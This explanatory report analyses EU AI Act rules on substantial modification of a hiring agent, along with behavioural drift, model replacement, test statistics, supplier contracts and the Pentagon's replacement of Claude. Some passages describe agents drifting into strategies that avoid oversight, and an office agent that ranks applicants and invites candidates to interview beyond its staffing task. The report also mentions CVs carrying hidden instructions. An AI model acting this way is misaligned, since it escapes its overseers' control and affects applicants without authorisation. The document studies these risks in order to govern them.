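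"Intended purpose" means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A change of purpose can be a substantial modification even if the software stays the same.

### The product-law test behind the definition

The idea comes from EU product safety law, which the European Commission explains in its 2022 "Blue Guide". As Schnurr summarises the guide, a modified product counts as new if it meets three conditions: (1) its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; (2) the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and (3) someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

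The Blue Guide's test is whether a change creates a new hazard or increases risk, while the AI Act's test is only whether compliance is "affected". Read literally, the Act could treat a new model that ranks applicants more fairly as a substantial modification. A vendor would then have a reason not to reduce bias, because it would have to repeat its assessment each time it did. Recital 128 of the Act links the definition to product law, which supports a narrower reading that excludes harmless improvements. Even under that reading, the vendor has to test the new model before it can call the change an improvement, because a model that is fairer to women may be worse at reading foreign degrees.

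The Blue Guide allows a new assessment to reuse earlier tests and documents for aspects of the product that the modification does not affect. If the vendor changes only the way its agent reads scanned CVs, it may be able to reuse its earlier tests of the agent's access controls.

### How another company becomes the provider

If the vendor modifies its own agent, it remains the provider and carries out the new assessment. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

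- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although the companies may allocate the duties differently by contract;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Schnurr's main example is also a retailer. It buys a system that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The human resources department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and need a risk management system, technical documentation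 and a conformity assessment, which it is unlikely to have produced before.

If the added video feature inferred applicants' emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would also apply, and no conformity assessment could make the feature lawful.

### Six changes to the hiring agent

Schnurr then changes one part of the example at a time and leaves most of the answers open. The table applies the test to the hiring agent, assuming that the vendor's assessment did not cover the change unless otherwise noted.

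| Change | Example | Likely result | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap | The vendor installs a newer general-purpose model, and accuracy changes noticeably | Substantial, unless the vendor assessed the swap in advance | Disputed, because the Act does not specify how detailed the advance assessment must be |
| New tool | The agent can now search applicants' social media | Substantial | Fairly clear, because the tool adds new data and new risks of bias |
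| Revised instructions | "Prefer applicants without career gaps" | Substantial | Clear in this case, and equally clear that correcting a spelling mistake is not; disputed in between |
| Altered safeguards | The agent no longer refers doubtful cases to a recruiter | Substantial | Fairly clear, because human oversight is one of the requirements |
| Retraining | The vendor retrains the agent on the last 12 months of applications | Not substantial within limits that the vendor assessed | Disputed if results shift between groups of applicants |
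| Changed score weights | The retailer adjusts the weights on the vendor's settings page | Not substantial within the range that the vendor assessed | Disputed outside that range |

Changing the weights is the easiest of these to do by accident. Suppose the shop manager with the career gap scores 90 out of 100 for experience and 20 for continuous employment, and the shortlist cut-off is 75. If experience counts for 90% of the total and continuity for 10%, her score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. If the retailer changes the weights to 70% and 30%, without changing the code, the model or the data, her score falls to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 and she misses the shortlist.

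If the vendor assessed weights of up to 30% for continuity, it foresaw this change. If it tested only a weight of 10% but built a slider that goes up to 100%, the retailer might become the provider of a high-risk system by moving the slider. The vendor can prevent that by limiting the slider to the range it tested.

Many agents send their requests to a model that its developer, not the agent's vendor, hosts and can update. Article 25(1) covers any "other third party" that makes a substantial modification, so on a literal reading the model's developer could become the provider of a hiring agent it has never seen. The more sensible reading is that the vendor accepted such changes when it connected its agent to a model that someone else could replace.

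Schnurr also considers a retailer that extends the system from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies. He thinks a move from one use on the high-risk list to another, such as from recruitment to promotion, can be presumed substantial. It is less clear whether an expansion within recruitment is substantial. But if the vendor's instructions limit the agent to entry-level jobs, ranking applicants for a shop manager's job already goes beyond the purpose that the vendor assessed, and the retailer would have a weak case for calling that a minor extension.

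#### Guidance and small changes

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25 (European Commission, *Article 96*), but it sets no date for either. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the guidelines the Commission has promised. The Commission does not appear to have published either set by early December 2026, so the rules' main threshold is still unclear with a year left for companies to prepare.

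Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical device software does. He also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, where the test is whether an update brings new threats or makes known risks more likely or more serious. That test would work well for a new tool but would be less helpful for a change in score weights, where the risk is unfairness rather than attack.

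He wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, because frequent reassessment could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included his paper, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions. His argument is reasonable, but he recognises that it leaves a gap for small changes that add up. If each of 12 monthly updates lowers the share of women on shortlists by half a percentage point, no single update looks important, but together they lower it by six points.

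Schnurr proposes checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and weighing these checks against the extra work for companies. The definition of substantial modification arguably supports this already, because it refers to the initial conformity assessment. On that reading, the vendor should compare each new version with the one it assessed rather than the previous one.

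### Adaptation, learning and drift

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone installing an update. According to Bristows, Nannini and colleagues distinguish between foreseen adaptation, continued learning and behavioural drift.

In foreseen adaptation, the agent adjusts to the task in ways that the provider tested. For example, the hiring agent might read a Brazilian applicant's CV and choose an approved tool to convert her grades. This is unlikely to be a substantial modification. In continued learning, new data changes the agent itself, as when the provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions. Under Article 43(4), this is not a substantial modification if the provider set limits on the changes beforehand.

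Behavioural drift is a gradual change that nobody planned or approved. Bristows gives examples of an agent that finds new ways of using its tools, builds up memories that alter its work, or develops strategies that happen to avoid oversight. Suppose the hiring agent keeps notes between vacancies. A recruiter rejects three people who live far from the shop, and the agent records that this retailer prefers local applicants. Six months later, the model and instructions are the same as on the day of the assessment, but the agent is ranking people largely by postcode, which may disadvantage some ethnic groups.

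The definition does not require a person to make the change, so drift of this kind could be a substantial modification. The drift probably would not make the retailer the provider, because Article 25(1) applies to a party that makes the modification. The vendor would have to reassess the agent, but it might not notice the drift.

Drift is different from changes in the world around the agent. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the agent's rankings may become less accurate although nothing in the agent has changed. That is hard to describe as a change to an AI system, but the vendor would still have to deal with it, because the system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life.

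#### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, because the vendor has to know whether the agent still matches the system it assessed. Foreseen adaptation, continued learning and drift may all look the same from outside. For example, each might lead the agent to shortlist the same eight people. Without a history of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, the vendor cannot tell which occurred, so it cannot show that its assessment still applies.

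The best reply is that the provider can build the agent so that drift is traceable. Bristows recommends saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and controls at fixed intervals, comparing its behaviour with a baseline from the conformity assessment, and raising an alert when the difference passes a set threshold. An investigator could then find the note about local applicants and the week in which it began to affect the rankings. The vendor could also delete the agent's memory after each vacancy, which would remove this source of drift.

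Under this reply, the claim still holds but is much less alarming, because it becomes a design requirement rather than a conclusion about high-risk agents. The requirement is not hard to meet for a hiring agent, but it is harder for an agent that has to remember its work for months, such as one that manages a hospital's supplies, because deleting its memory would make it less useful. The saved versions may also be incomplete if a model developer hosts the model and changes it without notice.

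Even with complete records, people may not notice the drift quickly. Suppose the share of shortlisted applicants who have career gaps falls from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor would need about 900 shortlisted people from before the change and 900 from after it. At eight per shortlist, that is more than 110 vacancies in each period. Running the same test applications through a copy of the agent every week would be quicker, as long as the copy includes the live agent's memory. Because the applications stay the same, any lasting shift in the results suggests that the agent has changed.

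### An update that harms another system

Comparing an agent with its own baseline does not help if the damage occurs in a different system. Schnurr imagines a hospital that links four systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and takes A's rating into account.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
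- System D helps to allocate beds and decide when patients go home, partly on the basis of C's results.

A's provider recalibrates its model on newer data, making the model more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the providers of B and C validated their systems on A's old scores.

This could hurt a patient. Suppose C uses its tighter thresholds for patients with a risk above 10%, and the update lowers A's score for an 80-year-old patient from 12% to 8%. The new score may be more accurate, but C's provider chose the 10% line because it worked with the old scores. C now applies its looser thresholds to her and may raise the alarm too late. D might then release her bed because C has reported nothing wrong.

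On a literal reading of Article 3(23), no system in this chain has undergone a substantial modification, because A changed as planned and nobody changed the others. If the draft rule treating linked systems as one applied here, A's update would be a change to the combined system, and the hospital might be that system's provider, but neither point is settled.

Other duties partly fill this gap. C's provider must monitor its system after the sale and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty arguably falls on the hospital, because it decided to feed A's scores into C. A's provider may also owe C's provider information under a supplier agreement, but the two companies may not know the hospital has connected their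 products.

The hospital seems the right party to check the chain, since it may be the only one that knows the chain exists. But it can do this only if A's provider warns it before the update and explains how the scores will change. A notice that accuracy has improved for elderly patients would give the hospital little reason to test System C.

### When a high-risk purpose emerges

The hospital's systems all have a stated purpose. A general-purpose agent may acquire a high-risk use that nobody chose for it.

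Schnurr starts with an easy case, in which a company turns a general chat system into a recruiting tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the intended purpose, even though the chat system works as before.

The outcome is less clear if a company gives the same chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare applicants' skills and degrees. University teachers might use it to write exam questions and model answers, then grade students by hand against those answers. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many such organisations into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. However, a recruiter who reads only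 the summaries relies on the assistant for what she knows about each applicant.

Agents make the problem worse because they choose their own steps. Suppose a shop manager in Lyon asks a general office agent to make sure the shop has enough staff for December. The manager expects it to rearrange the rota, but the agent finds 60 job applications in a shared mailbox, ranks them and invites six people to interview.

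Article 25(1)(c) does not fit this case well. It applies when a party changes the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its documents. The agent is not a party, and its behaviour cannot change those documents. Schnurr asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in which it acts.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification offer a partial answer. If the provider's instructions, contracts and marketing present a general-purpose system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the advertisements show a recruitment team using the product. The system is then high-risk from the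 start, and nobody has to prove that the shop manager changed its purpose.

This approach puts the duty on a company that knows the agent's abilities and profits from selling it for every task. But it could make almost every general-purpose agent high-risk in recruitment, education, credit and several other areas at once, and no provider could sensibly assess one product for all of them. The draft lets providers avoid this by clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses, and many surely will.

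But if the office agent's provider has properly excluded recruitment, the draft does not make the provider responsible for what happened in Lyon. The best remaining argument is that the retailer changed the agent's purpose by giving it a staffing task and access to job applications. Holding the retailer responsible on that basis seems fair if the manager read and used the ranking, but harsh if she learned of the six invitations only when the candidates arrived for interviews. The provider could prevent the problem by making the agent stop when a task turns into recruitment, and the retailer could deny the agent access to the mailbox. The draft requires providers to describe the limits on use but does not expressly require them to build those limits into the software.

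### The original provider's duty to cooperate

A retailer that becomes a provider needs information that only the original provider has. For example, it can hardly assess a ranking model without knowing how the vendor tested it. Under Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of the modified system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. The vendor remains the provider of the versions it sells to everyone else.

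The European Parliament and Council made this duty more concrete in July 2026. Where relevant, the original provider must now:

- hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance;
- disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

They also allowed fines for breaching this duty or the duty to make supplier agreements. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

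The law firm Steptoe gives a substantial modification as an example of when a company may need the original provider's help. The original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This wording suggests that the vendor of a system that is already high-risk, such as the hiring agent, cannot refuse to help, because nobody can change that system into a high-risk one. The provider of the general office agent can use the exception.

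That gives providers of general-purpose systems two reasons to exclude high-risk uses: a consistent exclusion keeps the system out of the high-risk category and removes the duty to cooperate. A retailer that ignores the exclusion takes on a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them, so it would probably have to stop using the system for recruitment. Schnurr points out that the separate duty to make supplier agreements has no such exception, so a company that refuses to help under Article 25(2) might still owe help as a supplier. The July amendments did not resolve that conflict.

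The original provider also cannot fulfil its duty to cooperate unless it knows about the modification. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the company that modifies a system to inform the original provider. It is also unclear how far providers must monitor what their customers do. A general-purpose system may have thousands of business customers, and its provider may see only their requests to the model, not the products they have built.

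### Changing the model itself

A company that retrains a general-purpose AI model may also become the provider of a model, which the Act regulates separately from the agent. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations.

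Suppose the vendor of the hiring agent starts from an open model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common approximation for the training compute is six FLOP per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The vendor then trains the model further on 500,000 old job applications of 2,000 tokens each, and runs through them three times. That makes three billion tokens:

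6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁹) = 1.26 × 10²¹ FLOP

The vendor has used less than one thousandth of the threshold. Reaching it would take about five trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion applications read once each.

Freshfields explains that if the vendor does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes one third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The lower threshold, roughly 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, would still be about 26 times the compute the vendor used for training. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. The Commission will base its enforcement on this interpretation of the Act.

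Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how a change affects applicants. Training on 500,000 past hiring decisions could teach the model to reject people with career gaps, as previous recruiters did. The vendor would have used far too little compute to become a model provider, but it might well have made a substantial modification to its agent. Instructing the agent to reject such people would have a similar effect and require no training compute.

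The two sets of rules also treat new versions differently. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could retrain its model to follow instructions differently and release it under a new version number, and it would legally remain the same model. But the vendor that installs the new version in its hiring agent may have to assess the agent as a new system.

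## Managing changes of model, runtime and vendor

Most updates to the hiring agent will not make it a new system under the EU AI Act. Several duties still apply to these updates, which can make the agent's rankings worse or expose applicants' data.

Under the GDPR, the retailer must regularly test its security measures. It must also review its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses, when those risks change. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the vendor to have procedures for managing modifications, keep its technical documentation up to date and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the agent's life. Equality law applies to the results of an update, although it sets no procedure for making one. If a new model puts women at a disadvantage without justification, the retailer cannot defend itself by showing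 that the vendor installed the model.

### Who starts the change

| | The deployer's own change | A change the vendor pushes | A change forced by a vendor's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The retailer rewrites the instructions | The vendor installs a newer model, or the cloud company updates its runtime | A developer retires its model or goes bankrupt, or a government bans it |
| Who sets the date | The retailer | The supplier | The supplier, a court or a government |
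| Can the retailer refuse? | Yes | Only if its contract lets it keep the old version | No, though it may be able to negotiate more time |
| Main protection | Approval inside the company | Notice, and time to run its own tests | An alternative that the retailer has already tested |

Changes that a supplier pushes are the easiest to miss, especially changes to the runtime. Suppose the cloud company starts repeating any tool call that gets no reply within ten seconds. If the background-check service was just slow, the retailer pays twice and the service stores two enquiries about the same applicant. A runtime might also shorten long conversations to save money, removing an early instruction to ignore career gaps. The model is unchanged in both cases, so testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

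### Triggers and graded reviews

In its May 2026 framework, IMDA advises organisations to define in advance what will trigger a review. It names four types of trigger.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates, changes to tools | The background-check company changes how it matches names |
| Environmental | A new domain or business context | The retailer starts hiring warehouse staff |
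| Performance | Anomalous behaviour, worse results | Recruiters reject twice as many shortlists as last month |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | The high-risk rules take effect |

The last three can start a review even if nobody has touched the agent.

IMDA also suggests grading reviews by risk. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, could get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, could need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions might require the organisation to reassess the risks immediately.

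Grading a change by the worst harm it could do is safer than grading it by type. The instruction "Prefer applicants without career gaps" adds only five words to a prompt, but it could exclude hundreds of women. The drawback is that almost any change to a hiring agent could then count as critical, and the vendor might put off useful corrections to avoid the paperwork. Running automatic tests after every change, however small, would reduce that burden, because people would then need to examine only the changes that altered the results or gave the agent new powers.

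Someone also has to notice when a change happens. At PwC Singapore, a central team called the AI Factory designed the firm's report-drafting agents, selects their models and tools, and monitors for model changes. It handles updates through the standard change process instead of leaving them to the people who use the drafts. A separate risk team advises on controls, the owner of the use case is accountable for responsible use, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

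A central team can test a new model once for the whole firm. Without such a team, each user might correct an odd sentence and never learn that everyone else had the same problem. The team doesn't read every draft, so it still depends on users to report these problems. A small retailer could give the job to one named employee, who would have to rely more on the vendor's tests.

### Replacing one model, step by step

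Suppose the model developer announces that it will switch off the hiring agent's model in 90 days, and the vendor chooses a newer one.

The vendor needs an inventory of the agent's uses of the old model before that announcement. The agent may use the model to rank applicants, read scanned CVs, write the reasons on the shortlist and check its own drafts. For each use, the inventory should record the model's version, the instructions written for it, the tools it calls and the companies that depend on the result. Otherwise the vendor might replace the model for ranking and discover on day 91 that the agent can no longer read scanned CVs.

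The vendor then notifies the retailer of the date, the reason and any differences it already knows about. It should also say whether a new company will host the model or process data in another country, since either could require permission or a new legal basis. If the format of the agent's messages will change, the scheduling firm needs notice too.

In the risk review, which comes next, the vendor has to decide whether the replacement legally creates a new system, and both companies need to ask what the new model could do that the old one couldn't. If it can operate a web browser, for instance, the vendor should switch that ability off unless the task needs it. The reviewers should also set the pass marks for the tests before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent two months on a replacement will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

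The tests should cover whole tasks in the runtime that the agent will use. The vendor can run the old and new versions on the same invented vacancies, from the recruiter's request to the interview invitations, using copies of the outside tools. IMDA recommends different checks for different parts of the work. Software can verify which fields the agent sent to the background-check service, while a person or another model judges the written reasons. Some test tasks should be impossible, to see whether the agent stops and reports the problem. Others should have the agent try to open salary files, to confirm that the runtime still blocks access.

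If the results are good, the vendor can let the new version rank real applicants while recruiters continue to use the old rankings. This shows how the rankings differ without affecting anyone's chances, although the companies still need a lawful basis for processing the data a second time. The vendor can then release the new version in stages. IMDA suggests limiting the first stage by user, tool or system, for example by starting with experienced recruiters. A hiring agent should also switch models one vacancy at a time, so that the same model ranks everyone who applies for a given job.

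Rollback means returning to the previous version if something goes wrong. The vendor has to restore the old instructions, memory and tool settings along with the old model, because instructions written for the new model may not suit the old one. In this example, rollback is possible only until day 90, so a release on day 85 would leave five days to discover a fault. Rolling back doesn't withdraw rejection emails already sent. The vendor would need to find every vacancy for which the faulty version ranked applicants, so that the retailer could look at those applicants again.

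The last step is to update the technical documentation, the impact assessment and the recruiters' training, and to record exactly when each vacancy moved to the new version. Before the developer switches off the old model, the vendor should also run any tests needed for open complaints. For example, if the shop manager with the career gap has challenged her ranking, the vendor should resubmit her application to the old model before day 91, when that model will no longer be available.

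### What 300 clean test runs can prove

Suppose the vendor runs 300 whole tasks on the new version and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a series with no failures would occur only 4.9% of the time. For *n* runs with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

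| Test result | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30 runs | 9.5% |
| No failures in 300 runs | 1.0% |
| One failure in 300 runs | 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 runs | 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate may still be too high, since an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a month would fail ten times on average. The test is also less likely to detect lower failure rates. A version that fails once in 200 tasks would pass a 300-run test about 22% of the time.

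Agents can easily break the assumption that the runs are independent. If the vendor tests 30 vacancies ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 different situations. A model that handles a vacancy well once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per vacancy and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same vacancy. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones, and a clean series supports only a failure rate below about 5%.

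The calculation also assumes that live tasks resemble the test tasks and that the agent stays the same. Real applicants' CVs may differ from the test CVs, and some may contain hidden instructions. An agent with memory changes as it works, and a hosted model can change during the test.

Another assumption is that the vendor recognises every failure. If its checks detect only half of them, a series with no detected failures supports a true failure rate below about 2%, not 1%.

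Repeating the test makes it easier to pass by chance. Suppose the vendor fails, adjusts the instructions and tries again until it gets a clean series. If none of its adjustments helps and the true rate remains 1%, it still has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The vendor should set aside some test tasks that it never uses for adjustments and run them only at the end. It should also record failed attempts so that the retailer knows how many tries it took to pass.

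### Measured effects of a replacement

A new model version can do worse on particular tasks even if it is better overall. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, although the June version did better on some questions that required several steps of reasoning.

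Their programming test is more relevant to agents. On 50 problems, the share of answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person would have deleted the marks, but a runtime built for plain code would have failed on most of the tasks, even where the program was correct. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. This type of fault is still worth testing for, because an agent's runtime has to read the output of whichever model the vendor installs.

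Changes to the software and hardware around a model can also affect an agent's reliability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on the same command-line tasks with the same agent software, varying only the limits on computing resources across six settings. The success rate was six percentage points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%. A company that moved its agent to a cheaper server with tighter limits could therefore make it less reliable without changing the model.

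Neither experiment followed a working office agent through a replacement or measured discrimination or data leaks. Vaid's experiments on cheating come closer to measuring conduct, and they also showed large differences between models. These results are good evidence that a company should retest after a swap, but the retailer can't use them to predict how a particular new model will change its rankings.

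### Suppliers in finance

EU banks have much stricter rules than shops about relying on technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, which would normally include a hosted model or agent, although it does not mention AI agents by name.

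Under DORA, a financial firm must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to its software in a controlled way. It must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and it remains responsible for complying with the law even when it uses these suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier. For these services, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect the service, and the firm needs an exit strategy with an adequate transition period.

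US bank supervisors, by contrast, have left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on model risk. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex statistical and quantitative models, including AI models other than generative and agentic ones. A footnote excludes those as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls through their own risk management.

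The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

| | DORA | US model-risk guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | No |
| Does it cover agents? | Yes, as part of a firm's technology | No |
| What does it provide on changes? | Firms must test, approve and record them | Validation and monitoring should take account of model changes |
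| What does it provide on supplier contracts? | Required terms, with stricter ones for critical functions | No required terms |

When a bank's agent handles loan applications by calling a conventional credit-scoring model, the US exclusion means that the guidance covers the model but not the agent. Yet the agent chooses the figures to enter and decides what to do with the score. Even a validated model could produce a wrong score if the agent entered a customer's monthly income as her annual income.

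The old methods may not work as well for agents. Supervisors can compare a default forecast with the loans that later defaulted, but an agent's work often has no single correct outcome. Still, much of the guidance on suppliers would suit agents well. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a vendor's model even if its code is secret, monitor its results and document any customisation. A bank could adopt those practices for its agents without waiting for new guidance.

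New guidance may not come soon. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies were planning a request for information on AI models, including agents. They had not yet issued it when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) on 9 July. UK firms, by contrast, can follow the FCA's expectations for agents.

### What to put in the contract

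The retailer is not a financial firm, so it has to negotiate most of these protections itself. IMDA advises companies to ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls. But its advice on contracts does not cover version pinning, notice of changes or exit terms, which matter most when a component changes.

- Version pinning lets the customer stay on a specified version until it chooses to move. The clause should cover the vendor's instructions and safeguards as well as the model, and set a minimum period during which the old version will remain available. It needs an exception for urgent security fixes, with notice as soon as possible afterwards.
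- A notice clause should list the changes that require warning and how much warning each needs. Thirty days may be enough for a new model if the retailer already has a set of tests, but too short if it has to write them. The vendor also needs matching terms from its own suppliers, because it cannot give 30 days' notice of a change that the model developer makes without telling it.
- Audit access should include traces, test results and the right to run the customer's own tests. A certificate that the vendor passed an audit last year says nothing about a model it installed last week.
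- Incident reports should cover harmful actions and serious errors in rankings, as well as data breaches. Under the GDPR, a company that controls personal data normally has 72 hours from learning of a reportable breach to notify the authority. A clause that gives the vendor a week to investigate before it tells anyone would therefore be a bad idea.
- Exit terms should give the customer a period of continued service and a copy of its data, traces and agent settings in a usable format. They should also say who keeps old logs, since a complaint may arrive after the contract has ended.

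A customer that pins an old model version keeps that version's faults, and may have to make several years' worth of changes at once when the developer retires it. A reasonable compromise is to pin a version long enough to test its successor and then move.

Large customers can negotiate such clauses, but a small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. In the EU, the Data Act gives customers of many cloud services a right to switch provider after no more than two months' notice, but another vendor's agent may rank applicants differently. If the retailer cannot get notice of changes, the weekly test applications that help detect drift can also reveal an unannounced update.

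### The Pentagon's forced replacement of Claude

A customer may also have to replace a model that works well. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them for the Pentagon. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

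The replacement took longer than that. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products then in use in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. According to the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products after missing its end-of-August target.

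One reason for the delay was that other companies had built Claude into their own systems. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Contractors had the same problem on a smaller scale. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Before starting removal, a contractor without an up-to-date inventory had to ask every software supplier which model it used.

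It is hard to tell how well the replacements work. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the migration, told Vincent and other reporters that users of the military's Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He gave no measurements and had an obvious interest in calling the transition a success. Another official said 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed this largely on the government's platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison therefore reflects the runtime and permissions at least as much as the models.

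Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model. A second supplier helps only if the customer keeps testing its model, because instructions and tools that work with one model may fail with another. Staff can also serve as a backup, but IMDA warns that those who leave a task to agents may forget how to do it. The retailer should therefore make sure its recruiters can still fill a vacancy without the agent.

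#### The legal position

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows an agency to exclude a supplier if this is necessary to protect national security and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. On 25 September, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on Anthropic's practice of building restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing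 government users' tasks. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted in response to the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for AI regulation.

The ruling gives customers a practical reason to ask which tasks a model will refuse and whether the developer can add restrictions later. It applies a US procurement statute, so it does not make every model with safeguards a security risk in law. Restrictions also protect people, so most companies should test a model for refusals before relying on it, not demand one without safeguards.

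On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases on which to base a forecast. As of early December 2026, no decision on the request has been reported, and the panel's ruling stands.

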